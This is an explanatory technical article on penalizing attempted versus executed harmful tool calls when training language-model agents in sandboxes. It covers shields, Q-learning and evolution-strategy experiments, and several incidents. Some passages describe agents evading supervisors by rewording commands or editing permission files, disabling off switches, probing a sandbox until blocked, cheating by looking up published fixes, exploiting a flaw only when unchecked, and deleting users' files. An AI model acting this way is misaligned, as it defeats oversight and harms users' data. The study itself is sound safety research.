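# Penalizing attempted versus executed harmful actions in sandboxed agent training

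## What a training sandbox does with a dangerous tool call

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software as well as write text. Its developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. The model uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, short structured text that names the tool and supplies the arguments. A surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Agents in training make mistakes, some of which delete things, so they usually train in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where tool calls cannot affect real systems if the isolation holds.

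A sandbox complicates scoring because it can block a harmful action that the agent attempted. Suppose an agent issues a command that would wipe a customer database, and the sandbox refuses to run it. The designer can still subtract reward because the agent issued the command, which is an *attempt penalty*. Under a *consequence penalty*, the designer subtracts reward only when harm occurs in the environment, so this agent loses no reward. The two rules may teach different habits, and the difference matters most once the agent leaves the sandbox and its calls can reach real files unblocked. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long argued over the same choice for people who try to do harm and fail.

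### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, an agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, explains that when an agent is built on a language model, the model itself is the policy. The model receives an *observation*, mostly text such as the user's request or the output of the last command, and produces an *action*. An action can be plain text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, or a tool call, which fetches information or changes the state of the environment. The model then receives a new observation and acts again, until the *episode* ends. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, also called a run or a rollout. The agent never observes the whole state. For example, it can list the files in a folder without learning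 whether copies exist elsewhere.

The *reward* is a number the grader assigns, either once at the end of the run (say, 1 if the task succeeded) or in smaller amounts along the way. A penalty is a negative amount added to the reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

The model writes its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so several runs of the same task turn out differently. *Policy-gradient* methods use this variation to train the model without showing it a correct sequence of calls. REINFORCE, one of the earliest, subtracts a baseline representing an ordinary score from a run's score. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the run's actions more probable if the difference is positive and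 less probable if it is negative.

The baseline can come from other runs of the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drew wide interest after the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with it, has the model attempt one task several times over. *CacheRL* (2026), a training method for tool-calling agents, uses groups of sixteen. Each run then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

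Four runs that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. Four runs that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 get the same advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a small difference in reward can change the model as much as a large one if the group has no larger differences. If every run earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

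Standard GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, as the formulas in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) show, so the update does not single out the call that earned the score. If a run did well despite a clumsy detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. The method in *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) masks the tools' replies and computes the loss over the agent's own tokens only, because the model did not write the replies and training on them can make learning unstable. An error message from a sandbox therefore affects learning indirectly, through what the agent writes after reading it and through the final score.

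### Four ways to handle the call

When an agent issues a command to delete a folder, the environment can block it, simulate the result, run the command in a throwaway copy, or do something else.

The most familiar response is a *block*, which means refusing to run the call. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a training environment that intercepts each tool call, decodes it, checks that the requested function exists, runs it and returns the result. A block skips the running step. A folder the agent tried to delete stays where it was, and the agent normally reads an error message such as "permission denied". Everyday products use blocks too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the default sandbox for the company's coding agent Codex switches off network access and confines file edits to the current workspace.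 Rules of this kind depend on a file's location, which is a rough guide to whether anyone would miss the file. They will stop some harmless calls (*false alarms*) and let through some harmful ones inside the workspace.

A grader who looks at a blocked run has the text of the call and a record of the refusal, but no damage to examine. The grader can judge whether the deletion would have hurt anyone only from what the designer already knows about the folder. A grader who looks only at the files can't tell whether the agent tried to delete the folder, because it is intact either way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tests whether agent software enforces its own boundaries, deals with this by counting a block only after confirming that the attempt took place. In some tests, it also replaces the model with a script that always issues the forbidden call, to check whether the software stops it.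 Runs with a real model are still needed to show whether an agent would make the call at all.

The environment can instead return a *faked success*, a reply reporting that the call worked when nothing changed. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in an evaluation of models that hand tasks to other models. Its sandbox sends nothing to any real system and returns a synthetic reply in the correct format, so the run continues as if the call had succeeded. The evaluation was meant to measure willingness to act rather than the success of any particular attack, so recording the calls is enough. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, the model that received the delegated task issued at least one malicious call on 65.3% of 49 hazardous tasks. *CacheRL* trains on cached replies because live tools are expensive. In *SafeAgent* (2025), a second language model writes the reply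 from the user's instruction, the history of the run and the current call.

In such a run, the agent reads an ordinary success message. If it then checks how much disk space is free, the simulator has to account for the deletion and report a larger number, or its replies will be inconsistent. The grader sees every call but has no changed files to inspect. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the missing information. The 30 models it tests receive simulated replies during the test, and a separate program later replays the stored calls against an invented organization, with synthetic employees, job candidates and files, to find out what the calls would have changed.

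A sandbox can avoid faking results by running the command on a copy of the file system, which the designer throws away after the run. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 716 coding-agent tasks, each in a fresh container made with Docker, a program for packaging isolated environments. The agent sees the real output of its commands, and its changes last for the rest of the run. Sometimes it damages the workspace so badly that the run cannot continue. This design gives the grader the most evidence: the commands, their outputs, the conversation, a record of what changed, and an answer key that the model never sees. Of the 13 models tested, the safest (Claude Opus 4.6) still committed a harmful violation in 54.7% of the runs that counted, but every task contains a deliberate trap, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. A container cannot hold a copy of the internet,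 so *SABER* still has to fake the replies to network calls, using simulated services.

The remaining option, *action replacement*, predates language-model agents. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as having a checker examine each action the agent proposes and carry out a safe one instead if it cannot verify that the proposed action is safe. The replacement may be a random choice among the safe actions or the output of a fallback controller. In the folder example, the sandbox might move the folder to a holding area and return the normal output of a deletion. The agent sees the result of the executed action but is not told about the switch. Such a checker is usually called a shield, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the agent "does not even need to know that it is shielded". The grader can compare the proposed and executed calls only if the log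 records both. A log of executed calls alone would show no deletions, even if the agent proposed one in every run.

### Issued, effective, harmful

These arrangements separate three events that usually coincide outside a sandbox: the agent issues the call, the call takes effect, and harm follows. A penalty can attach to any of them. If the sandbox blocks a deletion, only the first occurs. If the deletion goes through but removes only a stale cache, the first two occur without harm. A deletion causes harm only if somebody needed the files, which can't be determined from the command alone.

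Finding harmful tool calls in a transcript requires separating them from harmless ones. Of about 194,000 trials in *Lumen-bench*, 17,791 contained a tool call. Bonás and colleagues removed 913 in which the model only read from a database and 56 whose calls had empty or trivial arguments, leaving 16,822. These still included defensive calls, such as a message alerting the compliance department, and calls that would have failed on execution. A language model judge made the final cut, and it agreed with a human labeller on 89% of 83 cases. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this sorting, because in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive call, the model refused or objected in words but made the harmful call anyway.

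Sha and colleagues attach their reward to this first event. When the user's request is malicious, their rule penalizes any output that contains the tag marking a tool call, whatever the call would have done. This is broader than a penalty on harmful attempts, since it penalizes a harmless lookup as much as a deletion. The rule could also miss attempts to invoke tools without the tag, so Sha and colleagues added a classifier that checks whether the reply amounts to a refusal. *RUBAS* (2026), another training method, grades the whole run on four scales, two of which cover the safety of the tool use and of the arguments.

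For the second event, the grader compares the environment before and after. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, checks whether files still exist and whether their hashes (short fingerprints that change when the contents do) still match. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history, and the grader checks that the other entries are still there. OpenAI seems to have used a similar check in training GPT-5.3-Codex. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them.

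Action logs and checks of the final state can each miss things that the other catches. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on the upkeep of computer infrastructure. A review of action logs from 515 trials found 22 actions that probed the grading system, including one setup in which the agent ran the grading script and read the reward files. Reading a file doesn't change it, so a check of the final state could easily miss this. Conversely, a check that data survived can fail even if no single command looked suspicious. *SABER* counts a run as a violation if a command matches a list of harmful patterns or if the state changes in a forbidden way. A language-model judge can add violations but cannot cancel the ones that the rules find. A matching command therefore counts even if it fails. This is reasonable caution in a benchmark, but a designer who copied the rule into a training reward would be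 penalizing attempts and effects together, perhaps unintentionally.

### The disk-space example

Cleanup is a good setting for comparing penalties because the request is innocent but the quick way to satisfy it can be disastrous. OpenAI's system card warns that instructions like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. *SABER* includes a task in which an agent must free disk space and can either relocate specific files or delete broadly. In real use, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux as saying that a handful of such deletions happened, most often when users had granted full access and run Codex without its sandbox. According to Sottiaux, the model deleted the home directory by mistake while trying to set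 up a temporary one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI had already documented the model's tendency to take destructive alternatives instead of asking the user.

In the simplified running example, an agent must free disk space. It earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.02 for each tool call, to account for time and computing. The safe route takes six calls, in which the agent finds large files and confirms that nobody needs them. The short route deletes one big folder in a single call. With probability *p*, that folder holds the user's only backup, which the agent cannot tell beforehand. The sandbox can detect this, and it blocks the deletion exactly when it would be harmful. After a block, the agent takes the safe route, having already used one call. Where the reward penalizes executed harm, the penalty is 1.

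| What happens in the run | Calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the safe route | 6 | 0.88 |
| The agent deletes the folder, which held nothing important | 1 | 0.98 |
| The sandbox blocks the deletion and the agent takes the safe route | 7 | 0.86 |
| The deletion destroys the backup and the reward penalizes the harm | 1 | −0.02 |

The last row cannot occur while the block is in place. The table does not yet include a penalty for attempts. To keep false alarms out of the arithmetic for now, the example assumes that the sandbox correctly identifies every harmful deletion. This is an idealization, since the rules in actual products are based on location and permission.

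## Which action the agent learns from, the one proposed or the one carried out

A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from records. A basic record contains the state the agent was in, the action, the state that followed and the reward. Normally the action the agent proposes is also the one carried out. But if an agent asks to delete a folder and the sandbox does something else, the record could name either the deletion or the substitute. The choice affects how the agent behaves after training, because the reward makes the recorded action more or less likely in future.

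### Two rewards for a corrected action

Alshiekh and colleagues faced this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. When their shield replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action, the environment gives a reward for the safe action. That reward clearly belongs to the safe action, but it is less clear what reward the unsafe proposal should get, and the paper gives two answers.

The designer can give the proposed action a negative reward even though it was never carried out, so the agent learns that the action is unsafe without causing a violation. Alternatively, the designer can give the proposed action the same reward as the action carried out in its place. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder and the sandbox, without telling the agent, moves it to another disk instead. This frees the space and completes the task in one call, for a reward of 0.98. Under this rule, the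 agent learns that deleting the folder earned 0.98.

Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. If the proposal shares the substitute's reward, an optimal policy can easily include unsafe proposals, because the shield makes each of them harmless and the agent never has to learn to avoid them. Without the shield, the same request deletes the folder. If the designer punishes the proposal, the final policy may still include unsafe actions. A finite punishment can be smaller than what the agent gains from the action, and the agent is punished only in situations where it tried something unsafe, so it may have learned nothing about a situation it first meets after training.

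They also showed that a shield need not stop the learning algorithm from converging. The usual model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action, and chance. A shield and an environment together form another such process, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with a shield. This holds only if the agent observes any internal state the shield keeps and the shield chooses substitute actions by a rule that doesn't change over time. The agent converges to a policy that is good in the shielded environment but may be bad in others.

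### Four ways to record a blocked call

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al.) sorts the possible records into four *learning tuples*. In these tuples, *s* is the state, *a* is the proposed action, *ã* is the executed action, *s′* is the next state and *r*(*s*, *ã*) is the environment's reward for the executed action. The table applies each tuple to a blocked deletion in the disk-space example. It treats the block as replacing the deletion with doing nothing, which reinforcement-learning researchers commonly count as an action. The call reduces the reward by 0.02, and the penalty is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration.

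| Learning tuple | General form | What the algorithm records for the blocked deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (*s*, *a*, *s′*, *r*(*s*, *ã*)) | Deleting: −0.02 |
| Adaption penalty | (*s*, *a*, *s′*, *r*(*s*, *ã*) − penalty) | Deleting: −0.52 |
| Safe action | (*s*, *ã*, *s′*, *r*(*s*, *ã*)) | Doing nothing: −0.02 |
| Both | The adaption penalty and safe action tuples together | Deleting: −0.52. Doing nothing: −0.02 |

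These rewards are for a single step. After a blocked step, the agent can still finish the task by the safe route and earn 0.88, which the algorithm counts toward the value of that step.

With the naive tuple, an agent that asks to delete the backup only wastes one call. A consequence penalty has the same effect whenever the block works. The adaption penalty is an attempt penalty, or more exactly a penalty for triggering the safety check, so the agent is also penalized for false alarms.

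The safe action tuple contains no information about deletion, so the agent's estimate of the value of a deletion doesn't change. The tuple also fits poorly when the sandbox blocks the action, because the next state includes an error message that doing nothing would not have produced. It fits better when the sandbox carries out a real substitute, such as moving the folder.

Only one of the two answers from Alshiekh and colleagues is on this list, because their agent always learns from the substitute too. Punishing the proposal gives the "both" tuple. Giving the proposal the same reward as the substitute amounts to combining the naive and safe action tuples, which is not one of the four.

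The choice of tuple depends partly on the algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms update the policy from actions that the current policy chose. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions from other sources, such as an older policy or a human. Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive tuple to suit on-policy learning because the current policy proposed the action. They consider the safe action tuple a better match for off-policy learning because it pairs the outcome with the action that produced it, which came from the safety check.

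The survey lists 17 general-purpose methods that replace unsafe actions or move them to the nearest safe one. Six of these train with the adaption penalty, five with the naive tuple and two with the safe action tuple, while the other four fit none of these labels or lack this information. The adaption penalty also did best in the survey's own experiments. For robots, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, such as two motor commands. Krasowski and colleagues note that such a distance may not exist when the actions are separate options rather than points on a scale. For example, there is no obvious distance between a shell command that wipes a home directory and one that lists its contents, so a designer would have to rate the severity of each call some other way.

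### The case for learning from the executed action

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives advice on *actor-critic* algorithms that seems to contradict the naive tuple. These algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor uses this estimate to improve. If a safety filter changes the action, Bista writes, the critic should learn from the executed one. Otherwise it attributes outcomes to actions that nobody carried out. In the disk-space example, a critic that learned from the proposals would learn that deleting the backup leaves it intact, which is true only inside the sandbox.

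The advice applies to the critic, so the designer can still penalize the actor for what it proposes. The method in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed and executed actions at every step and trains the critic on the executed one. The actor's training objective includes a penalty on the proposed action, equal to the sum of the squared amounts by which that action breaches each safety limit. Because this attempt penalty is not part of the reward, it does not distort the critic's estimates of what actions do.

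*SAFTER* (2026), another method for control problems, also trains its critics on the executed action, but it computes the actor's update through the filter, which removes the part of the update that points straight across the safety limit. A proposal slightly over the limit and one far over it lead to the same executed action, so the critic's estimate does not steer the actor toward the milder one.

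Learning only from safe actions also has a drawback. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses a robot that handles a bag. Its critic learned from data produced by a cautious safety policy. That data included few of the ordinary task actions, such as dragging the bag along a table, that the critic has to evaluate in deployment. A critic for a computer agent would have the same gap if every deletion in its training data had been replaced with a harmless action.

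Learning from proposals has a different problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call *action aliasing*. When a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, however extreme they are. In one illustration, a simulated quadrotor's policy had not reached the safe set of actions after 50 updates, because the critic's estimates were flat in the direction of that set. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Blocking is a severe case of aliasing because requests to delete one old log and to wipe the home directory can both return "permission denied", and without a penalty they earn the same reward for that step.

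### Algorithms that ignore an override

The learning algorithm matters as well as the designer's choice of which action to record. Some algorithms end up behaving as if nobody had intervened. Orseau and Armstrong wanted this result when they studied agents that a human operator sometimes interrupts. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of their work, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), they worried that an agent expecting rewards from a course of action may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the operator's red button. They looked for algorithms that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

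*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility. At each step, with some probability, an interruption policy takes over from the agent's own policy. That probability may grow during training, but it must leave the agent enough freedom to learn. The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns a policy that would be optimal without any further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, has this property under conditions on exploration. Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, does not have it, but a small change is enough to provide it.

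*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this from interruptions to any change in the agent's actions. It defines a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds to the usual Markov decision process a function *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*) that gives the probability that the environment carries out action *a* when the agent has policy π and is in state *s*. The *virtual policy* π describes the actions the agent proposes, and the *empirical policy* describes the actions carried out. The two are the same when actions are not modified. A simple constraint sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would act in other states before letting it proceed.

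Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the version that Langlois and Everitt analyse, each step updates the estimate for the executed action *ã*:

*Q*(*s*, *ã*) ← *Q*(*s*, *ã*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *ã*)]

Here α is the size of the update, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the next state. When the supervisor replaces a deletion with an abort, the update changes the estimate for aborting, not the one for deleting. Because of the maximum, the update also values the next state as if the agent were free to take the best action there, even if the supervisor always prevents it. The estimates therefore converge to the correct values for an environment with no supervisor, and the agent proposes whatever would be best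 without one.

*Direct reward maximization* doesn't require knowing which action caused what. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many slightly different policies, measures the total reward of each and moves toward the ones that scored well. The supervisor's interventions affect that total, so the search favours policies that score well despite them, including policies that evade them. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways to evade an intervention. The agent can change its policy so that it no longer triggers the intervention, or it can bring about a state in which the intervention no longer applies, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. A coding agent could do the first by rewording a command to get past a filter, and the second by editing the file that lists its permissions.

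Sarsa can ignore interventions or partly account for them, depending on the variant. It resembles Q-learning, but uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy and ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the environment will carry out, so it takes future interventions into account but ignores the one that may affect the current choice. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, yet they treat interventions the same way. This contradicts earlier researchers, who had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm was on-policy or off-policy.

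The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment carries out every action in every state infinitely often during training. A sandbox that always blocks an action violates this assumption. If no deletion ever goes through, the estimate for deletion never changes from its starting value, and what the agent does without the block depends on that starting value. Learning from executed actions gives the right estimates for an unsupervised environment only if the supervisor sometimes lets the actions it would block go through.

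### The simulated-oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a tiny environment with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw. Honest completion gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Aborting carries a penalty of 3. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort.

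Each of the four algorithms ended with the same choices in all 100 of its training runs. The average reward in the last column follows from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
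| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that worked in reality and was honest throughout would average 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started with this policy because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates, then switched to something worse. The supervisor repeatedly caught the Q-learning agent, but each intervention was recorded as −3 for aborting rather than for exploiting, so the estimated value of exploiting stayed at 3.

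Empirical Sarsa's value estimates account for the supervisor making it abort in reality, so it stays in simulation, where nobody checks. It never learns that behaving honestly in simulation would lift the restriction. The evolution strategy does learn this, though it needs far more training data than the others. It gives up the reward of 1 on its occasional visits to the simulation and collects 3 in reality.

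The evolution strategy easily earns the most reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may still be preferable, because they misbehave openly and so reveal to the supervisor that the reward is flawed. The evolution strategy's policy passes every check but exploits the flaw when unchecked. The environment is too small to show how often a large model would find such a policy, but it shows that an algorithm can find one by trial and error, without any representation of the supervisor.

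### The off switch and the whisky

The same four algorithms were tested in two grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, the agent walks to a goal through a spot where a supervisor may stop it permanently, but it can first press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random moves then replace most of the agent's choices.

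None of the four algorithms learned the sensible behavior, which is to leave the off switch alone and skip the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. (On the off-switch test, individual runs of virtual Sarsa moved back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.) An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions has no incentive to resist a supervisor, but for the same reason it doesn't account for damage to its own ability to act.

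A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by changing what is recorded in the whisky test. If the designer records the move the agent chose, before any random replacement, the drunken stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds to that move. Langlois and Everitt call this kind of intervention a *state transition* rather than an action modification. Q-learning takes state transitions into account, so it would learn to avoid the whisky. It would still ignore the off switch if the interruptions there stayed action modifications.

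This works only when the intervention depends on what the agent proposes in its current state. The supervisor in the simulated-oversight experiment looks at what the agent would do in a different state, and relabelling individual steps cannot turn that into a state transition.

### What this implies for language-model agents

Agents built on language models normally learn from the action they propose. When a sandbox blocks a deletion, the update applies to the tokens the model generated, including the deletion call. Those tokens don't include what the sandbox did instead, which is usually nothing. This is the naive tuple, or the adaption penalty if the designer subtracts reward for the attempt.

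By Langlois and Everitt's reasoning, the block is then a state transition. To the learning algorithm, asking to delete the backup is an action that produces an error message and leaves the backup in place. Language-model agents should therefore adapt to blocks, as the evolution strategy did, rather than ignore them, as Q-learning does. They should learn the policy that earns the most reward with the block in place, which may be a poor policy without it.

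This is an inference. Langlois and Everitt trained small agents on toy problems, and none of the works in this section trained a language model. The closest theoretical support comes from Markgraf and colleagues, who compare treating a safety filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. For algorithms that choose actions at random and whose critic rates states rather than actions, they prove that the two treatments produce identical updates at every step. In both cases the update has this form:

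change in the policy ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the policy's parameters to make the proposed action *a* more likely. The executed action affects only the advantage, through the reward it earned. GRPO's update has the same basic form, but the theorem does not strictly cover it. The proof concerns robots and other systems with continuous controls, and it leaves out some common refinements of the basic algorithm. GRPO also has no critic.

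In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt report a result that seems to point the other way. They tested REINFORCE on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy averaged 0.55 by mostly proposing the worst action. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning at −0.46, and they left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. So a policy-gradient algorithm does not always adapt to interventions. In that test, however, the environment responded to the policy's probabilities and not to any particular proposal. A sandbox normally runs or blocks a call based on the call itself, which is the case where the state-transition view applies.

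The inference would also fail for oversight that covers more than the current call. Suppose a developer runs each new version of a model through a simulated test and restricts the versions that misbehave. This developer acts like the supervisor in the simulated-oversight experiment, and the updates within a single run would not capture the effect of the restrictions. But training many versions and keeping the ones that score best overall is a crude form of direct reward maximization, and could favour a version that behaves well only in the test.

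If the sandbox silently replaces a deletion call, the transcript still shows a successful deletion, and training reinforces that call if the run scores well. This is the rule that gives a proposed action its substitute's reward, and here too the shield must stay on.

A designer could instead edit the transcript to show the substitute action and train the model on that. But the model would not have produced the edited tokens, which is the mismatch that Krasowski and colleagues warn about for on-policy learning. Bista's advice to train the critic on the executed action does not help either, because GRPO has no critic. In standard GRPO training, the reward is therefore the main place to register that the agent asked for something harmful.

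## Penalizing only real consequences, and how agents learn to try until blocked

A penalty on real consequences targets the harm the designer wants to prevent, but it has no effect on what the agent learns if the sandbox blocks every harmful call. The agent never receives the penalty, whether it is set at 1 or 1,000, and a blocked attempt only wastes a call.

### When trying first pays

In the disk-space example, the safe route earns 0.88. Trying the deletion first earns 0.98 if it goes through and 0.86 if the sandbox blocks it, which happens with probability *p*. The expected reward for trying first is therefore

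0.98 × (1 − *p*) + 0.86 × *p* = 0.98 − 0.12*p*

This exceeds 0.88 whenever *p* is below about 0.83 (0.10 ÷ 0.12), so training favours trying first even if four out of five such folders hold somebody's only backup.

Suppose instead that the sandbox runs the deletion in a throwaway copy, so that a harmful one goes through and costs 1. The expected reward for trying first is then

0.98 × (1 − *p*) − 0.02 × *p* = 0.98 − *p*

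which exceeds 0.88 only when *p* is below 0.10. The task and the penalty are the same in both cases. For any risk between 0.10 and 0.83, the block teaches the agent to delete first, while executed harm teaches it to check first.

The 0.83 threshold depends on the number of calls, not on how much each call is penalized. Trying first saves five calls if the deletion goes through and wastes one if it is blocked. If *p* is the probability of a block, trying first is worthwhile when 5 × (1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* is below 5/6. If the safe route took 20 calls, the threshold would be 0.95. The more calls a proper check takes, the more the block encourages the agent to skip it.

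With several folders, the agent faces the same choice after each block, and the same threshold applies. At a risk of 0.5, it should keep trying folders until one deletion goes through, which takes two calls on average and earns about 0.96. This is *probing*, issuing doubtful calls to find out which ones the sandbox stops.

These thresholds are based on expected reward, and GRPO can shift them. It compares runs of the same task, so the folder holds the backup in every run of a group or in none. If all the runs in a group free the disk space and differ only in their route, dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.02 lost to a block count as much as the 0.90 lost to a destroyed backup. Training then favours trying first whenever *p* is below 0.5, with or without the block. The thresholds move back towards 0.83 and 0.10 if the groups also contain runs that fail for other reasons, and they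 stay at exactly those values if the algorithm leaves out the division.

### A cheap test that disappears in deployment

The safe route takes six calls to gather unnecessary information. With the block in place, the agent can test a folder in one call, losing 0.02 in reward and putting no file at risk. This is efficient inside the sandbox.

In deployment without a block, the same agent starts with the same deletion. It can still do the careful check, but it has learned to begin that check after an error message, and now none arrives. The deletion succeeds, and the agent reports that it has freed the space. At a risk of 0.5, this policy averages 0.92 in training. If the designer scored it in deployment with a penalty of 1 for harm, it would average 0.48, against 0.88 for the safe route. The training results give no warning, because the reward went up and no files disappeared. Experiments that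 remove the block are needed to show how far language models actually carry over such a habit.

Practitioners see agents try dangerous things in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes training on real software bugs with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It warns that an agent with unrestricted command-line access "will explore dangerous commands", and recommends filtering the commands it can run, partly to stop it from "winning" by sabotaging the tests.

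An agent gains from probing only while it can't predict the block. If the sandbox stops every call of a recognizable kind, *p* is close to 1 for that kind and the agent gains almost nothing by trying. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which something like this may have happened. The agents were supposed to fix bugs in public software, and late in training they found ways to look up the published fix. The developers blocked calls that combined a repository link with a network command, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The report lists penalties for runs that exceed the turn limit and for malformed tool calls, but none for a blocked call. The developers reviewed the runs afterward and found that the cheating had effectively stopped, but they don't distinguish between agents that stopped trying and agents that only stopped succeeding. In either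 case, the blocker had made the calls useless, so the result gives no reason to expect that agents would avoid them without it.

### Free calls, leaky blocks and explained refusals

If there is no penalty per call, every route in the example earns 1, so the reward does not change whether the agent tries first or checks first; it keeps whichever habit it started with. Few training set-ups are this neutral. A limit on the number of turns, for example, favours short routes. Any penalty per call, however small, restores the threshold of 0.83.

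*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to penalize failed calls even where calls themselves carry no penalty. Its method subtracts a small amount from the reward whenever the agent receives an observation it has already seen in the same episode. If every refusal reads "permission denied", the first goes unpenalized and each later one is penalized, whichever call triggered it. This discourages a long series of probes, but in the disk-space example the first probe is the one that deletes the backup once the block is gone. The method also depends on identical error messages. If the sandbox worded each refusal differently, every refusal would be a new observation and the agent would receive no penalty.

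Blocking also lets some harmful actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier protects users of a product, but these rates give an idea of how accurate blocking could be in a training sandbox.

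Suppose a training block misses a share *m* of harmful deletions and the grader penalizes each miss. Trying first then pays when *p* is below

0.10 ÷ (0.12 + 0.88*m*)

At a miss rate of 17%, the threshold is 0.37. The size of the penalty matters again because the agent sometimes receives it. At a miss rate of 1%, a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.78 and a penalty of 100 gives 0.09. But such a rare penalty is hard to learn from. Even if all sixteen runs in a group tried a harmful deletion, only about one group in seven would contain a miss.

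The grader may also miss the same deletions as the block, for example because both use the same classifier. A missed deletion then earns the full 0.98. The threshold becomes 0.83 ÷ (1 − *m*), which is just over 1 when *m* is 17%, so trying first earns more reward on average even if the folder certainly holds the backup. The misses also aren't random. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Patterned errors are worse in training than random ones because the agent can learn the pattern.

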